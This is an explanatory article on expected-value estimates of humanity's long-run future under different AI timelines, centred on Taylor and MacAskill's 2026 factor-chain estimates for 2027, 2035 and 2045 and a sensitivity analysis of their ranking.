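# Expected-value estimates of the future under different AI timelines

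## What an expected-value estimate of the future is

An expected-value estimate of the future under different AI timelines compares how good the long-run future is likely to be if advanced artificial intelligence arrives by one date or by another. Some philosophers, economists and AI forecasters make these estimates to learn whether humanity would gain or lose by delaying the most powerful systems. Others treat the arrival date as outside their control and want to know which dates their own work and money should prepare for. Most of the estimates are back-of-envelope calculations with few inputs, and most of those inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The arithmetic is often just multiplication, so a reader who disputes an input can replace it and recalculate the result.

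### Expected value and conditional value

The expected value of an option is the sum, over every outcome it could have, of the outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV(option) = Σ P(outcome, given the option) × V(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, at 4.4 against 4. Comparing futures in this way therefore requires judging how much better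 one is than another, as well as ranking them, and that is much harder when the outcomes are the futures of civilisations.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person must follow expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four apply to some extent to a subject as large and uncertain as the long-run future.

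The conditional value of the future is its expected value given that a stated scenario holds. The scenario might be that automated AI research arrives by 2035, or that there is no AI takeover, meaning that AI systems never gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits the value of the future by whether civilisation survives this century:

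EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future, given survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future, given no survival)

Extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. "Survival" means that nothing happens this century to guarantee a future of almost no value. The term for non-survival is therefore close to zero, and the expected value is approximately the probability of survival times the expected value given survival. With illustrative figures of 80% and 10%, that is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising the value given survival by one percentage point adds 0.008, eight times as much.

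Because the formula uses value "given survival", the chance of survival must be multiplied by the average value among the worlds that survive, which can differ from the average among all worlds. Some numbers that Forethought invented for a related point illustrate the difference. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world faces a 2% risk of catastrophe and would otherwise reach 19% of the best feasible value; a badly run one faces a 38% risk and would otherwise reach 1%. The averages are again 80% survival and 10% value, and their product is again 0.08. But well-run worlds survive more often, so the average value among surviving worlds is 12%. The correct expected value is 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.01, or about 0.096, which is a fifth higher.

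### AI timelines and their milestones

An AI timeline is the date by which AI reaches a named milestone, or a probability distribution over that date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for a broad distribution because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to trust a narrow range of years, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. Single years are still useful for calculation. An estimator can calculate a conditional value for each of a few years, and can then weight the results by the probability of each year to get one overall figure.

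Three milestones recur. Automated AI R&D is the point at which AI systems do all the research that improves AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly uses narrower terms than AGI, because people use AGI to mean many different things. An "automated coder" can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. A "superhuman AI researcher" makes all of the project's human researchers obsolete, which amounts to automating AI R&D. The next level is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than many people set for AGI. A superintelligence must outperform the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

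These points may be months or years apart. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers only the time until automated AI R&D and leaves out "takeoff", the further time to superintelligence. Current forecasts also differ by milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect automated AI R&D in 2027 but put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at only 35–65%.

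The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the point when every human occupation could be fully automated. Some timelines refer to something other than a capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the events people have in mind include the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of things, and the moment when AIs are visibly in charge. Forecasts also depend on conditions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not describe a world that deliberately slows AI down.

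The choice of which milestone counts as "AI" affects the estimated value of the future as well as the date. "AI in 2035" could mean automated research in 2035 and superintelligence a few months later, with little time for governments to react. It could also mean superintelligence in 2035, after automated researchers had been at work for several years and institutions had adapted to them.

### How to build an estimate

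Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) shows the usual construction clearly. Its steps, put generally enough to cover other estimates, are these:

1. Fix the milestone and a few dates. Forethought takes automated AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and sketches the world at each date: which country leads, how far AI has spread through the economy, how fast progress goes afterwards.
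2. Choose a unit of value and decide what counts as zero.
3. Split the outcome into factors or branches. Factors are conditions that must all hold for the future to go well, such as avoiding a catastrophic war. Branches are outcomes that exclude one another, each with its own value.
4. Assign a number to every part for every date. For factors, each probability should assume that the earlier conditions have held.
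5. Combine the numbers. Factors multiply. For branches, multiply each probability by the value of its outcome and add up the products.
6. Compare the dates by dividing one result by another.

The third step involves a choice between a chain of factors and a set of branches. A chain is simple to fill in, but it treats the failure of any one condition as the loss of all value. Forethought openly adopts this simplification and describes its own assumptions as too strong. Branches let an estimator assign partial value to a mediocre future, but they require guessing more numbers.

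The useful output is the ratio between results for different AI arrival dates, because any factor that is the same at every date cancels. For example, nobody has a good figure for the chance that a civilisation which survives this century will also survive the next billion years. An estimator can leave that chance out if it is the same whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2045, but leaving it out biases the comparison if it differs between the dates.

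A ratio of values also needs a fixed zero. If two futures have values of 0.2 and 0.3, the second is 50% more valuable. If 1 is added to both values, the second is still more valuable, but only by about 8%. So a claim that one timeline's future is "50% more valuable" has a definite meaning only once the estimator has said which outcome has zero value, usually extinction.

### Four units and two views of who counts

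One common unit is the share of the best achievable future's value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of its value, and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%. A future is worth half as much as the best one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and near-term extinction. Likewise, rating a peaceful, prosperous but unambitious future at 10% means judging a guarantee of it to be exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction.

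A second unit is the chance of survival, which requires no such judgments because it counts all surviving futures equally. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a model of this type by Binder (2021), which weighs the risk that builds up with each year of waiting against the one-time risk of launching a superintelligence.

In his own paper, Bostrom counts years of life. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. These years can be weighted by quality of life to give quality-adjusted years.

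Economists tend to use economic welfare, the total benefit that people get from what they consume over time. Jones (2024), again in Bostrom's summary, studies a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

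The choice of unit depends on a moral question about whose good counts. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts all the future generations whose existence depends on what people do now. The two views can conflict sharply over delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and on the person-affecting view a delay in life-saving technology is a loss to them that later flourishing cannot make up for. On the impersonal view those deaths still matter, but the future generations are so numerous that a small change in the chance of their existing can outweigh a long wait. Bostrom (2003) therefore concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space, rather than the speed of settlement.

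The share of the best achievable future and the chance of survival fit the impersonal view most naturally, while years of life for people alive today fit the person-affecting view. Economic welfare can fit either view, depending on whose consumption the planner includes. Two estimates can therefore support opposite conclusions about delay even if neither contains a mistake.

### An invented example

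Suppose automated AI R&D could arrive in 2030 or in 2045. Values are shares of the value of the best achievable future, and a future after a catastrophe is worth 0. The last column repeats the 2045 calculation with one input changed.

| | 2030 | 2045 | 2045, lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of avoiding it | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Value if avoided | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
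| Expected value | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For 2030, the full sum is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.28. For 2045, it is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.36. The expected value for the later date is about 1.29 times as high (0.36 ÷ 0.28).

Suppose a critic thinks fifteen more years of rivalry between states could leave power in worse hands by 2045. She lowers the value of a future without catastrophe from 0.45 to 0.30 for that date and accepts every other number. The expected value for 2045 falls to 0.24, so the earlier date's 0.28 is now higher, by a ratio of about 1.17. The two dates tie when the value of a future without catastrophe in 2045 is 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 0.35. This is its break-even value, the value of an input at which the recommended option changes. Because the two factors are multiplied, a 22% fall in either one from the original estimates would produce a tie. For the chance of avoiding catastrophe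 in 2045, that is a fall from 80% to about 62%.

Even the first result, with 2045 ahead, would not show that governments should delay AI until 2045. The table compares worlds where AI happens to arrive early or late, and those worlds differ in more than the date. Forethought points out that if improvements in AI are hard to achieve, timelines will be longer and progress after automation will also be slower. A late arrival for that reason may be safer partly because of the slower progress, and a deliberate pause would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

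The comparison depends as much on the unit as on the inputs. Measured by the chance of survival alone, 2045 is better, at 80% against 70% for 2030. The critic's objection doesn't change this, because it concerns only how good a surviving future would be. Counting years of life for people alive today would also require an estimate of how many of them will die between 2030 and 2045, which the table lacks.

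## Estimating the chance of a near-best future for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated how good the long-run future would be by default if automated AI R&D arrived by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 and no AI takeover followed. Their estimates appeared in January 2026 in the appendix to Forethought's note on short timelines. On their scale, a future under AI takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. They used the same chain of factors, but each entered their own numbers. Both ranked 2035 first, although Taylor's values are about four times as high as MacAskill's.

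### Three scenarios

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. Better software probably drives an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. One company or government could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. The rest of the world looks much as it did when the scenario was written. Few industries outside software have adopted AI widely, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems.

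In 2035 the United States will probably still lead in AI, but China has a substantial chance of being ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken the firms that lead today. AI at least as capable as that of early 2026 will have had about a decade to spread. Governments will be used to it, people will have better tools for reasoning, and science will move faster. There will also be more AI-generated propaganda and a higher risk of engineered disease.

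By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead. AI has long been part of the economy, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour to work on the problems of the transition during the intelligence explosion.

Forethought expects the later explosions to be slower, partly because they are more likely to depend on building chip factories. AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software improves fastest and chip production slowest, and AI will probably automate the faster processes earlier. The need to build factories gives institutions more warning, and it may also favour China, which could be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

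### From a near-best future to five factors

Taylor and MacAskill assume that near-best futures account for almost all of the expected value. If that is right, the chance of reaching one can serve as a proxy for the value of the future. They list the developments over the next century that would make a near-best future very unlikely, and estimate the chance of avoiding each.

The idea of a near-best future comes from *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in August 2025. In one of them, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be near-best. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even this world would achieve almost none of the value of the best feasible future. About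 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of that value. A society that spread much further could still lose most of the value through a single moral mistake, for instance about how to treat digital minds.

Even if few possible futures are near-best, people may still reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes two ways this could happen. Most people could come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, which they think is unlikely. Or a minority could hold such views and trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want.

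Most of the factors in the 2026 estimate are conditions for this kind of trade. Trade doesn't advance a moral view if nobody with power holds it, so it matters how many people share power and what they value. Bargaining also fails if one side extorts the other, or if a majority bans what a minority values most.

### The two sets of numbers

Each probability below assumes no AI takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it hold. The second-last row gives the product of each column, recalculated from the published inputs.

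| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
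| Near-best future, given all of these | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's value for 2035, for example, is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.275. Her published value for 2045 is 0.14, but the published inputs give 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157, so either the value or one of the inputs is wrong. MacAskill's 2045 figure is off only in the last digit.

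The error changes the size of the gaps between dates but not their order. Taylor's 2035 future is 93% more valuable than her 2045 one according to the published products, but 75% more valuable when recalculated from her inputs. For MacAskill, recalculating raises the figure slightly, from 58% to 62%. In the published products, the 2035 future is also more valuable than the 2027 one, by 29% for Taylor and 54% for MacAskill.

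The authors set the last factor to 1 because they had no strong opinion about how it changes with the date. It cancels when the product for one date is divided by the product for another, but it does affect the size of each product. If only half of the futures that met the first four conditions were near-best, every product would halve. The products are therefore upper limits on the chance of a near-best future under the authors' assumptions.

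The levels differ mainly because MacAskill is far more pessimistic about values. His products are close to his earlier view. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be, but he had raised that to 5–10% by *Convergence and Compromise*. Moorhouse warned in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that even a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could be far better than the present.

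Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 first, but their agreement supports that ranking less than two independent estimates would. They share a list of factors and several arguments, and MacAskill credits one of his to Taylor. They agree less about the other dates. Taylor's inputs make the 2027 future about a third more valuable than the 2045 one, while MacAskill's put the two within 4% of each other.

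### Why the numbers move with the date

**Concentration of power.** In these estimates, power counts as extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people end up controlling roughly all the world's resources, for instance after an AI-assisted coup. Taylor breaks her figure into two steps. A country first gains a decisive strategic advantage, and a very small group then takes control of that country.

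| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration follows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Extreme concentration follows | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Total risk | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |

For 2027 the total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 (China) + 0.85 × 0.22 (United States) = 0.237. Cases in which neither country gains a decisive advantage add no risk. The American risk falls steeply with time, because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world make a coup harder, and because the United States becomes less likely to dominate. The Chinese risk grows from 5 percentage points in 2027 to 25 in 2045. The total is lowest in 2035, when most of the American risk has gone and the Chinese risk has not yet peaked.

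The first two results round to Taylor's published 76% and 80%. For 2045 she published 75%, somewhat above the 72.5% that her component figures imply. She gave those figures as rough estimates, and using 72.5% would lower her 2045 product only to about 0.15.

MacAskill's estimates can be reconstructed in a similar way from his reasons. He puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60% for the three dates, and the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50%. Like Taylor, he puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% in China. For the United States he puts it at 10–20%, depending on the year. With 10% for 2035, the overall risk is 0.75 × (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.135, which matches his 86.5% chance of avoiding concentration. With 20% for 2027, the chance of avoiding it is 80.7%, close to his 80.1%. His 2045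 figure requires an American risk of about 16%, higher than in 2035, whereas Taylor's keeps falling.

**Other catastrophes.** This factor covers disasters other than takeover by AI or by people using it, mainly war and engineered pandemics. A disaster that left survivors would count if it made the long-run future worse, for example by weakening democracy. Both authors lower their estimate of the chance of avoiding such disasters by one or two percentage points from each date to the next, because if AI arrives later, there are more years in which one could happen. Taylor sees effects in both directions. Defences against bioweapons should improve with time, but more people will have had the means to make one for longer. A very fast takeoff might prevent a war, since one side could win before the other noticed a reason to fight, and a very slow one would leave time for treaties. MacAskill says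 the factor has little effect on the result.

**Good-enough values.** Enough of the people with power must hold values that would lead them to near-best values if they reflected well. Taylor gives 2027 a lower figure than 2035 because she thinks people in a hurry are especially likely to lock in values that are not quite right. Power could also rest with, say, 100 people, which is too many to count as extreme concentration but few enough to leave out important moral views. Compared with 2035, she thinks this is somewhat more likely in 2027, because of a rapid takeoff, and in 2045, because of a possible Chinese advantage.

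MacAskill worries about the same narrow distribution of power. He also gives some weight to a stricter standard, under which only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much wellbeing as possible, start close enough to the right values. He thinks such people are most likely to have power in 2035 and least likely in 2045.

Reflection fails if people fix their values too early, suppress important true ideas, or fall for ideas that corrupt their values in ways they would not endorse. Aggregation fails if people with good values can't reach a good bargain with the rest. Both authors expect an open society to help good ideas win, and Taylor thinks such a society is most likely on the 2035 timeline. She is more worried about AI-driven changes in values on the 2045 timeline.

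She also adjusts for what success on the earlier conditions implies about a world's competence. Avoiding coups and catastrophes is harder during a very fast takeoff than during a slow one, so a world that manages it is probably competent, and its success is stronger evidence that it will handle the next problem. This adjustment favours 2027, and it applies only because each factor is estimated assuming success on the ones before it.

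MacAskill's figure for 2045 is barely below his figure for 2035. He mentions Taylor's suggestion that competition between AI-made ideologies could be so fierce that only a state with tight control over information could withstand it, which would be a point in favour of Chinese dominance. He has particularly little confidence in this row, and Taylor describes her numbers for every factor except the concentration of power as "illegible guesses".

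### Futures that fall short of near-best

The main objection to this approach is that a future can miss the near-best target and still be worth a good deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that the target is small does not rule this out, as their toy model shows. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. The near-best threshold is 90% of the latter value, or about 0.43. Fewer than two futures in a thousand reach it, and they supply only about 3% of the expected value. The rest comes from worse futures, which are far more common. Near-best futures would supply most of the value only if outcomes clustered at the extremes, for instance because people who aimed at the target usually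 hit it and everyone else fell far short.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a related point in the discussion of MacAskill and finm's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). If value depends on a great many independent factors, fixing one still leaves the future failing on many others. He concluded that far more value lies in worlds where something, such as better reasoning and bargaining, makes many things go right together. MacAskill replied that the objection holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. The 2026 estimate has five factors, and its conditional probabilities can allow for successes that tend to occur together.

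In *Beyond existential risk* (2026), published the day before the note, MacAskill and Assadi argued against the view that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, agreed that this view is implausible but defended the weaker view that most lasting changes leading away from the best outcomes leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been.

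Futures that miss the target can change the comparison even if they are worth little, because they are so likely. Suppose each is worth 0.10 instead of 0. Taylor's value for 2027 becomes 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.10 = 0.289, and her value for 2035 becomes 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.10 = 0.343. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 shrinks from 29% to 19%. For MacAskill, who thinks most futures miss the target, it shrinks from 54% to about 15%. The dates stay in the same order only because the same 0.10 applies to each, and the order could change if failed futures were better at one date than at another.

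Futures can also be worse than nothing, and a chain of probabilities between 0 and 1 can't represent that. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises this objection to the 2025 essays, with the example of a civilisation that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse acknowledged the omission and explained that he and MacAskill wanted a more focused argument about improving good futures, not that they thought negative ones unlikely or unimportant. The omission especially affects the fourth factor, because the 2026 estimate gives a value of 0 to a future in which rival groups carry out threats against one another, and such a future could be far worse than that.

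### The premise about China

Much of the case against 2045 depends on China having more influence the later AI arrives. A reader of the note objected that this major premise is barely explained, and asked whether the authors simply expected American luck to run out. Forethought does give three reasons: Chinese companies would have more time to overtake Western ones, China would have more time to develop its own advanced chips, and a late intelligence explosion would favor a country that can expand industrial production quickly. These mechanisms are plausible but have no data behind them, and the authors disagree about how strong they are. MacAskill's inputs imply that China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 4.5% in 2027 to 15% in 2035 and 30% in 2045, roughly half of Taylor's figures at the first two dates and three-fifths at the last.

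Uncertainty about the future can explain some of the rise in China's chance of winning. If the United States is 95% likely to win a race that ends in 2027, another eighteen years of uncertainty should lower that figure. But uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much lower it should be, and an even split by 2045 is a strong claim given that China starts behind.

Other writers disagree about where the AI race is heading partly because they define success differently. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, holds that China is not winning, barring something unforeseen. A commenter there answered that China has a better chance in industrial automation, which might produce most of the strategic gains from AI. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States needs more electricity, a revived manufacturing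 base and wider use of AI by companies. Otherwise, it argues, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. Both views could be right, since China could be behind in 2026 and still take the lead by 2045.

However, China's industrial strength supports the estimate less than it first appears to. The same commenter thought that a win in industrial automation would be less decisive and less permanent than a takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence. Taylor counts Chinese influence as a risk of extreme concentration only when China gains a decisive advantage. If China only had the larger economy in 2045, that would not add to this risk, though it might still affect the later factors.

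The second part of the premise is that Chinese dominance would be much worse. Both authors put the chance of extreme concentration at 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. For 2045, Taylor puts it at only 7% if the United States gains one. Neither explains how they arrived at 50%. A reader who expects the two countries to behave more alike would have less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045, even if they accept every forecast about which country leads.

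Before doing the calculation, Taylor and MacAskill thought that later timelines would probably lead to better futures, because the short ones looked so chaotic and they had not fully appreciated how much China's prospects might improve with time. They now think the answer is far from obvious. They could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on a different day. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the value of a future without AI takeover can differ between timelines.

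## Which inputs drive that estimate and when its ranking flips

Each author's ranking of the three dates depends on twelve probability judgments, four for each date, with the fifth factor fixed at 1. To test how secure that ranking is, a reader can use uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, and sensitivity analysis, which finds the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that modellers often confuse the two. Because the estimate is a simple product, a reader can do most of both analyses with a calculator.

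### Logarithms turn the product into a sum

Recalculated from her inputs, Taylor's 2035 future is worth 0.2746 and her 2027 future 0.2101, a ratio of 1.31. That ratio is the product of four smaller ratios, one for each factor in the order of her table:

(0.80 ÷ 0.76) × (0.96 ÷ 0.97) × (0.65 ÷ 0.57) × (0.55 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 1.31

It is hard to say how much of a product comes from each factor, but easy to say how much of a sum does. Natural logarithms convert one into the other, because ln(a × b) = ln a + ln b. Taking the logarithm of each ratio gives

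0.05 − 0.01 + 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.27

and 0.27 is the logarithm of 1.31. A positive term favours 2035 and a negative one favours 2027. Small logarithms are close to percentages, so the 0.05 for concentration of power means that this factor alone makes the 2035 future about 5% more valuable. The same steps give the other comparisons. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Contribution to 2035's advantage | Taylor, over 2027 | MacAskill, over 2027 | Taylor, over 2045 | MacAskill, over 2045 |
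|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No other catastrophe | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Good-enough values | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Ratio | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.62 |

In Taylor's estimate, good-enough values account for about half of the advantage of 2035 over 2027, and reflection and aggregation account for more than a third. Extreme concentration of power accounts for less than a fifth in both her estimate and MacAskill's. This is surprising because Forethought's note describes the greater risk of such concentration as the main factor that lowers the value of the future on short timelines.

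The explanation may be that concentration of power affects two rows. The first row counts only extreme cases, while milder concentration, with power in the hands of about 100 people, lowers the values factor. If about a third of Taylor's gap in values comes from this milder concentration, then concentration of power overall is her largest reason to prefer 2035 to 2027. For MacAskill, the share would have to be about 56%. Neither gives the share, so the remark may be true of concentration in general, but it isn't true of extreme concentration as the table defines it.

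Taylor and MacAskill also prefer 2035 to 2045 by similar margins, but for different reasons. More than half of Taylor's margin comes from reflection and aggregation, which account for only 8% of MacAskill's. Nearly three-quarters of MacAskill's margin comes from values. They therefore support the same conclusion with partly separate arguments, and either argument could fail without the other.

China's growing influence, the main argument against late timelines, has only a small direct effect in Taylor's table. If a Chinese victory carried no more risk of extreme concentration than an American one at the same date, her chance of avoiding it would become 79% for 2027, 91.5% for 2035 and 94% for 2045. The 2035 future would still be 1.6 times as valuable as the 2045 one. So a reader who rejects her 50% risk of extreme concentration under Chinese dominance would also have to dispute the rows on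 values and reflection to overturn the ranking. Some of her pessimism in those rows is about AI-driven changes in people's values, which could happen whichever country led.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Taylor's 2035 future is 1.307 times as valuable as her 2027 future. Because each estimate is a product of its inputs, dividing any 2035 input by 1.307, or multiplying any 2027 input by 1.307, produces a tie. For example, the two futures tie if her 2035 input for good-enough values falls from 0.65 to about 0.50 (0.65 ÷ 1.307). The corresponding ratio for MacAskill is 1.563.

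| Change that makes 2027 tie with 2035 | Taylor, 2035 input | Taylor, 2027 input | MacAskill, 2035 input | MacAskill, 2027 input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 80% → 61% | 76% → 99% | 86.5% → 55% | none possible |
| No other catastrophe | 96% → 73% | none possible | 97% → 62% | none possible |
| Good-enough values | 65% → 50% | 57% → 74% | 19.5% → 12.5% | 16% → 25% |
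| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 55% → 42% | 50% → 65% | 41.6% → 27% | 34.5% → 54% |

"None possible" means that the input would have to exceed 100% to flip the ranking. On MacAskill's numbers, 2035 would stay ahead even if all risk of extreme concentration in 2027 were removed. On Taylor's, removing that risk would barely put 2027 ahead. The inputs in the values and reflection rows are the most likely to flip the ranking, since moderate changes are enough and these inputs have the least evidence behind them.

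In MacAskill's estimates, second place is much less secure than first, because his 2027 future is only 3.6% more valuable than his 2045 one. He gives 2045 a 40.1% chance of avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation. Raising that chance to 41.6%, his figure for 2035, would put 2045 ahead of 2027.

Analysts often draw one-at-a-time results as a tornado diagram, where each input's bar runs from the result at its low value to the result at its high value. Those values must span the plausible range for that input. If an analyst instead cuts every input by 10%, every bar in this model has the same length, because a 10% cut in any factor cuts the product by 10%. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, similarly criticize spider diagrams, which plot the result against equal percentage changes in all inputs and so rarely match real uncertainty.

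A more serious limit is that the other inputs may also be wrong. Taylor's ranking doesn't change if only one of two inputs falls: good-enough values in 2035, from 65% to 57%, or the chance of avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation, from 55% to 48%. If both fall, 2027 ties with 2035. The first drop only removes 2035's advantage on values, since 57% is also her figure for 2027.

Saltelli and colleagues use a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs to show how much one-at-a-time tests miss. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the equivalent cube, and with the eight inputs in the comparison between 2027 and 2035, it fills about 1.6%. One-at-a-time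 testing is still common. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing flexibility in investments, and found that 66% varied one input at a time. Only four used methods that vary all inputs together and measure how much each contributes.

One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, in which separate effects add up. Taking logarithms makes this estimate linear, so a reader can combine any set of changes by adding their logarithms. The joint change to Taylor's values and reflection inputs is ln(57 ÷ 65) + ln(48 ÷ 55) = −0.13 − 0.14 = −0.27, which exactly cancels 2035's advantage.

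### Putting errors on every input

Every input may be wrong, so we need to estimate how likely it is that 2035 comes out ahead. Suppose the logarithm of each factor's ratio has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Taylor's ratio for reflection and aggregation is 1.10, so the right ratio would lie between 0.90 and 1.34 about two times in three. Taylor calls her numbers guesses, so an error of this size is hardly pessimistic.

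If the four errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2027 is 0.268, or 0.67 standard deviations, which under a normal distribution means a 0.75 probability that the true difference is above zero. For MacAskill's advantage of 0.446, the probability is 0.87. Halving each error's standard deviation to 0.1 raises these probabilities to 0.91 and 0.99.

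If errors are equally large and independent at every date, the probability that 2035 beats both other dates is about 0.72 for Taylor and 0.80 for MacAskill. These odds are only moderate, although 2035 appears as a clear winner in both tables, and they assume that the model itself is right.

Independence between factors is a generous assumption. Someone who overestimates how open and well governed the world will be in 2035 will probably be too optimistic about concentration, values and reflection alike. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is 4 × 0.2² × (1 + 3ρ), and the probability that 2035 beats 2027 falls:

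| Errors of 0.2 in each factor's log ratio | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

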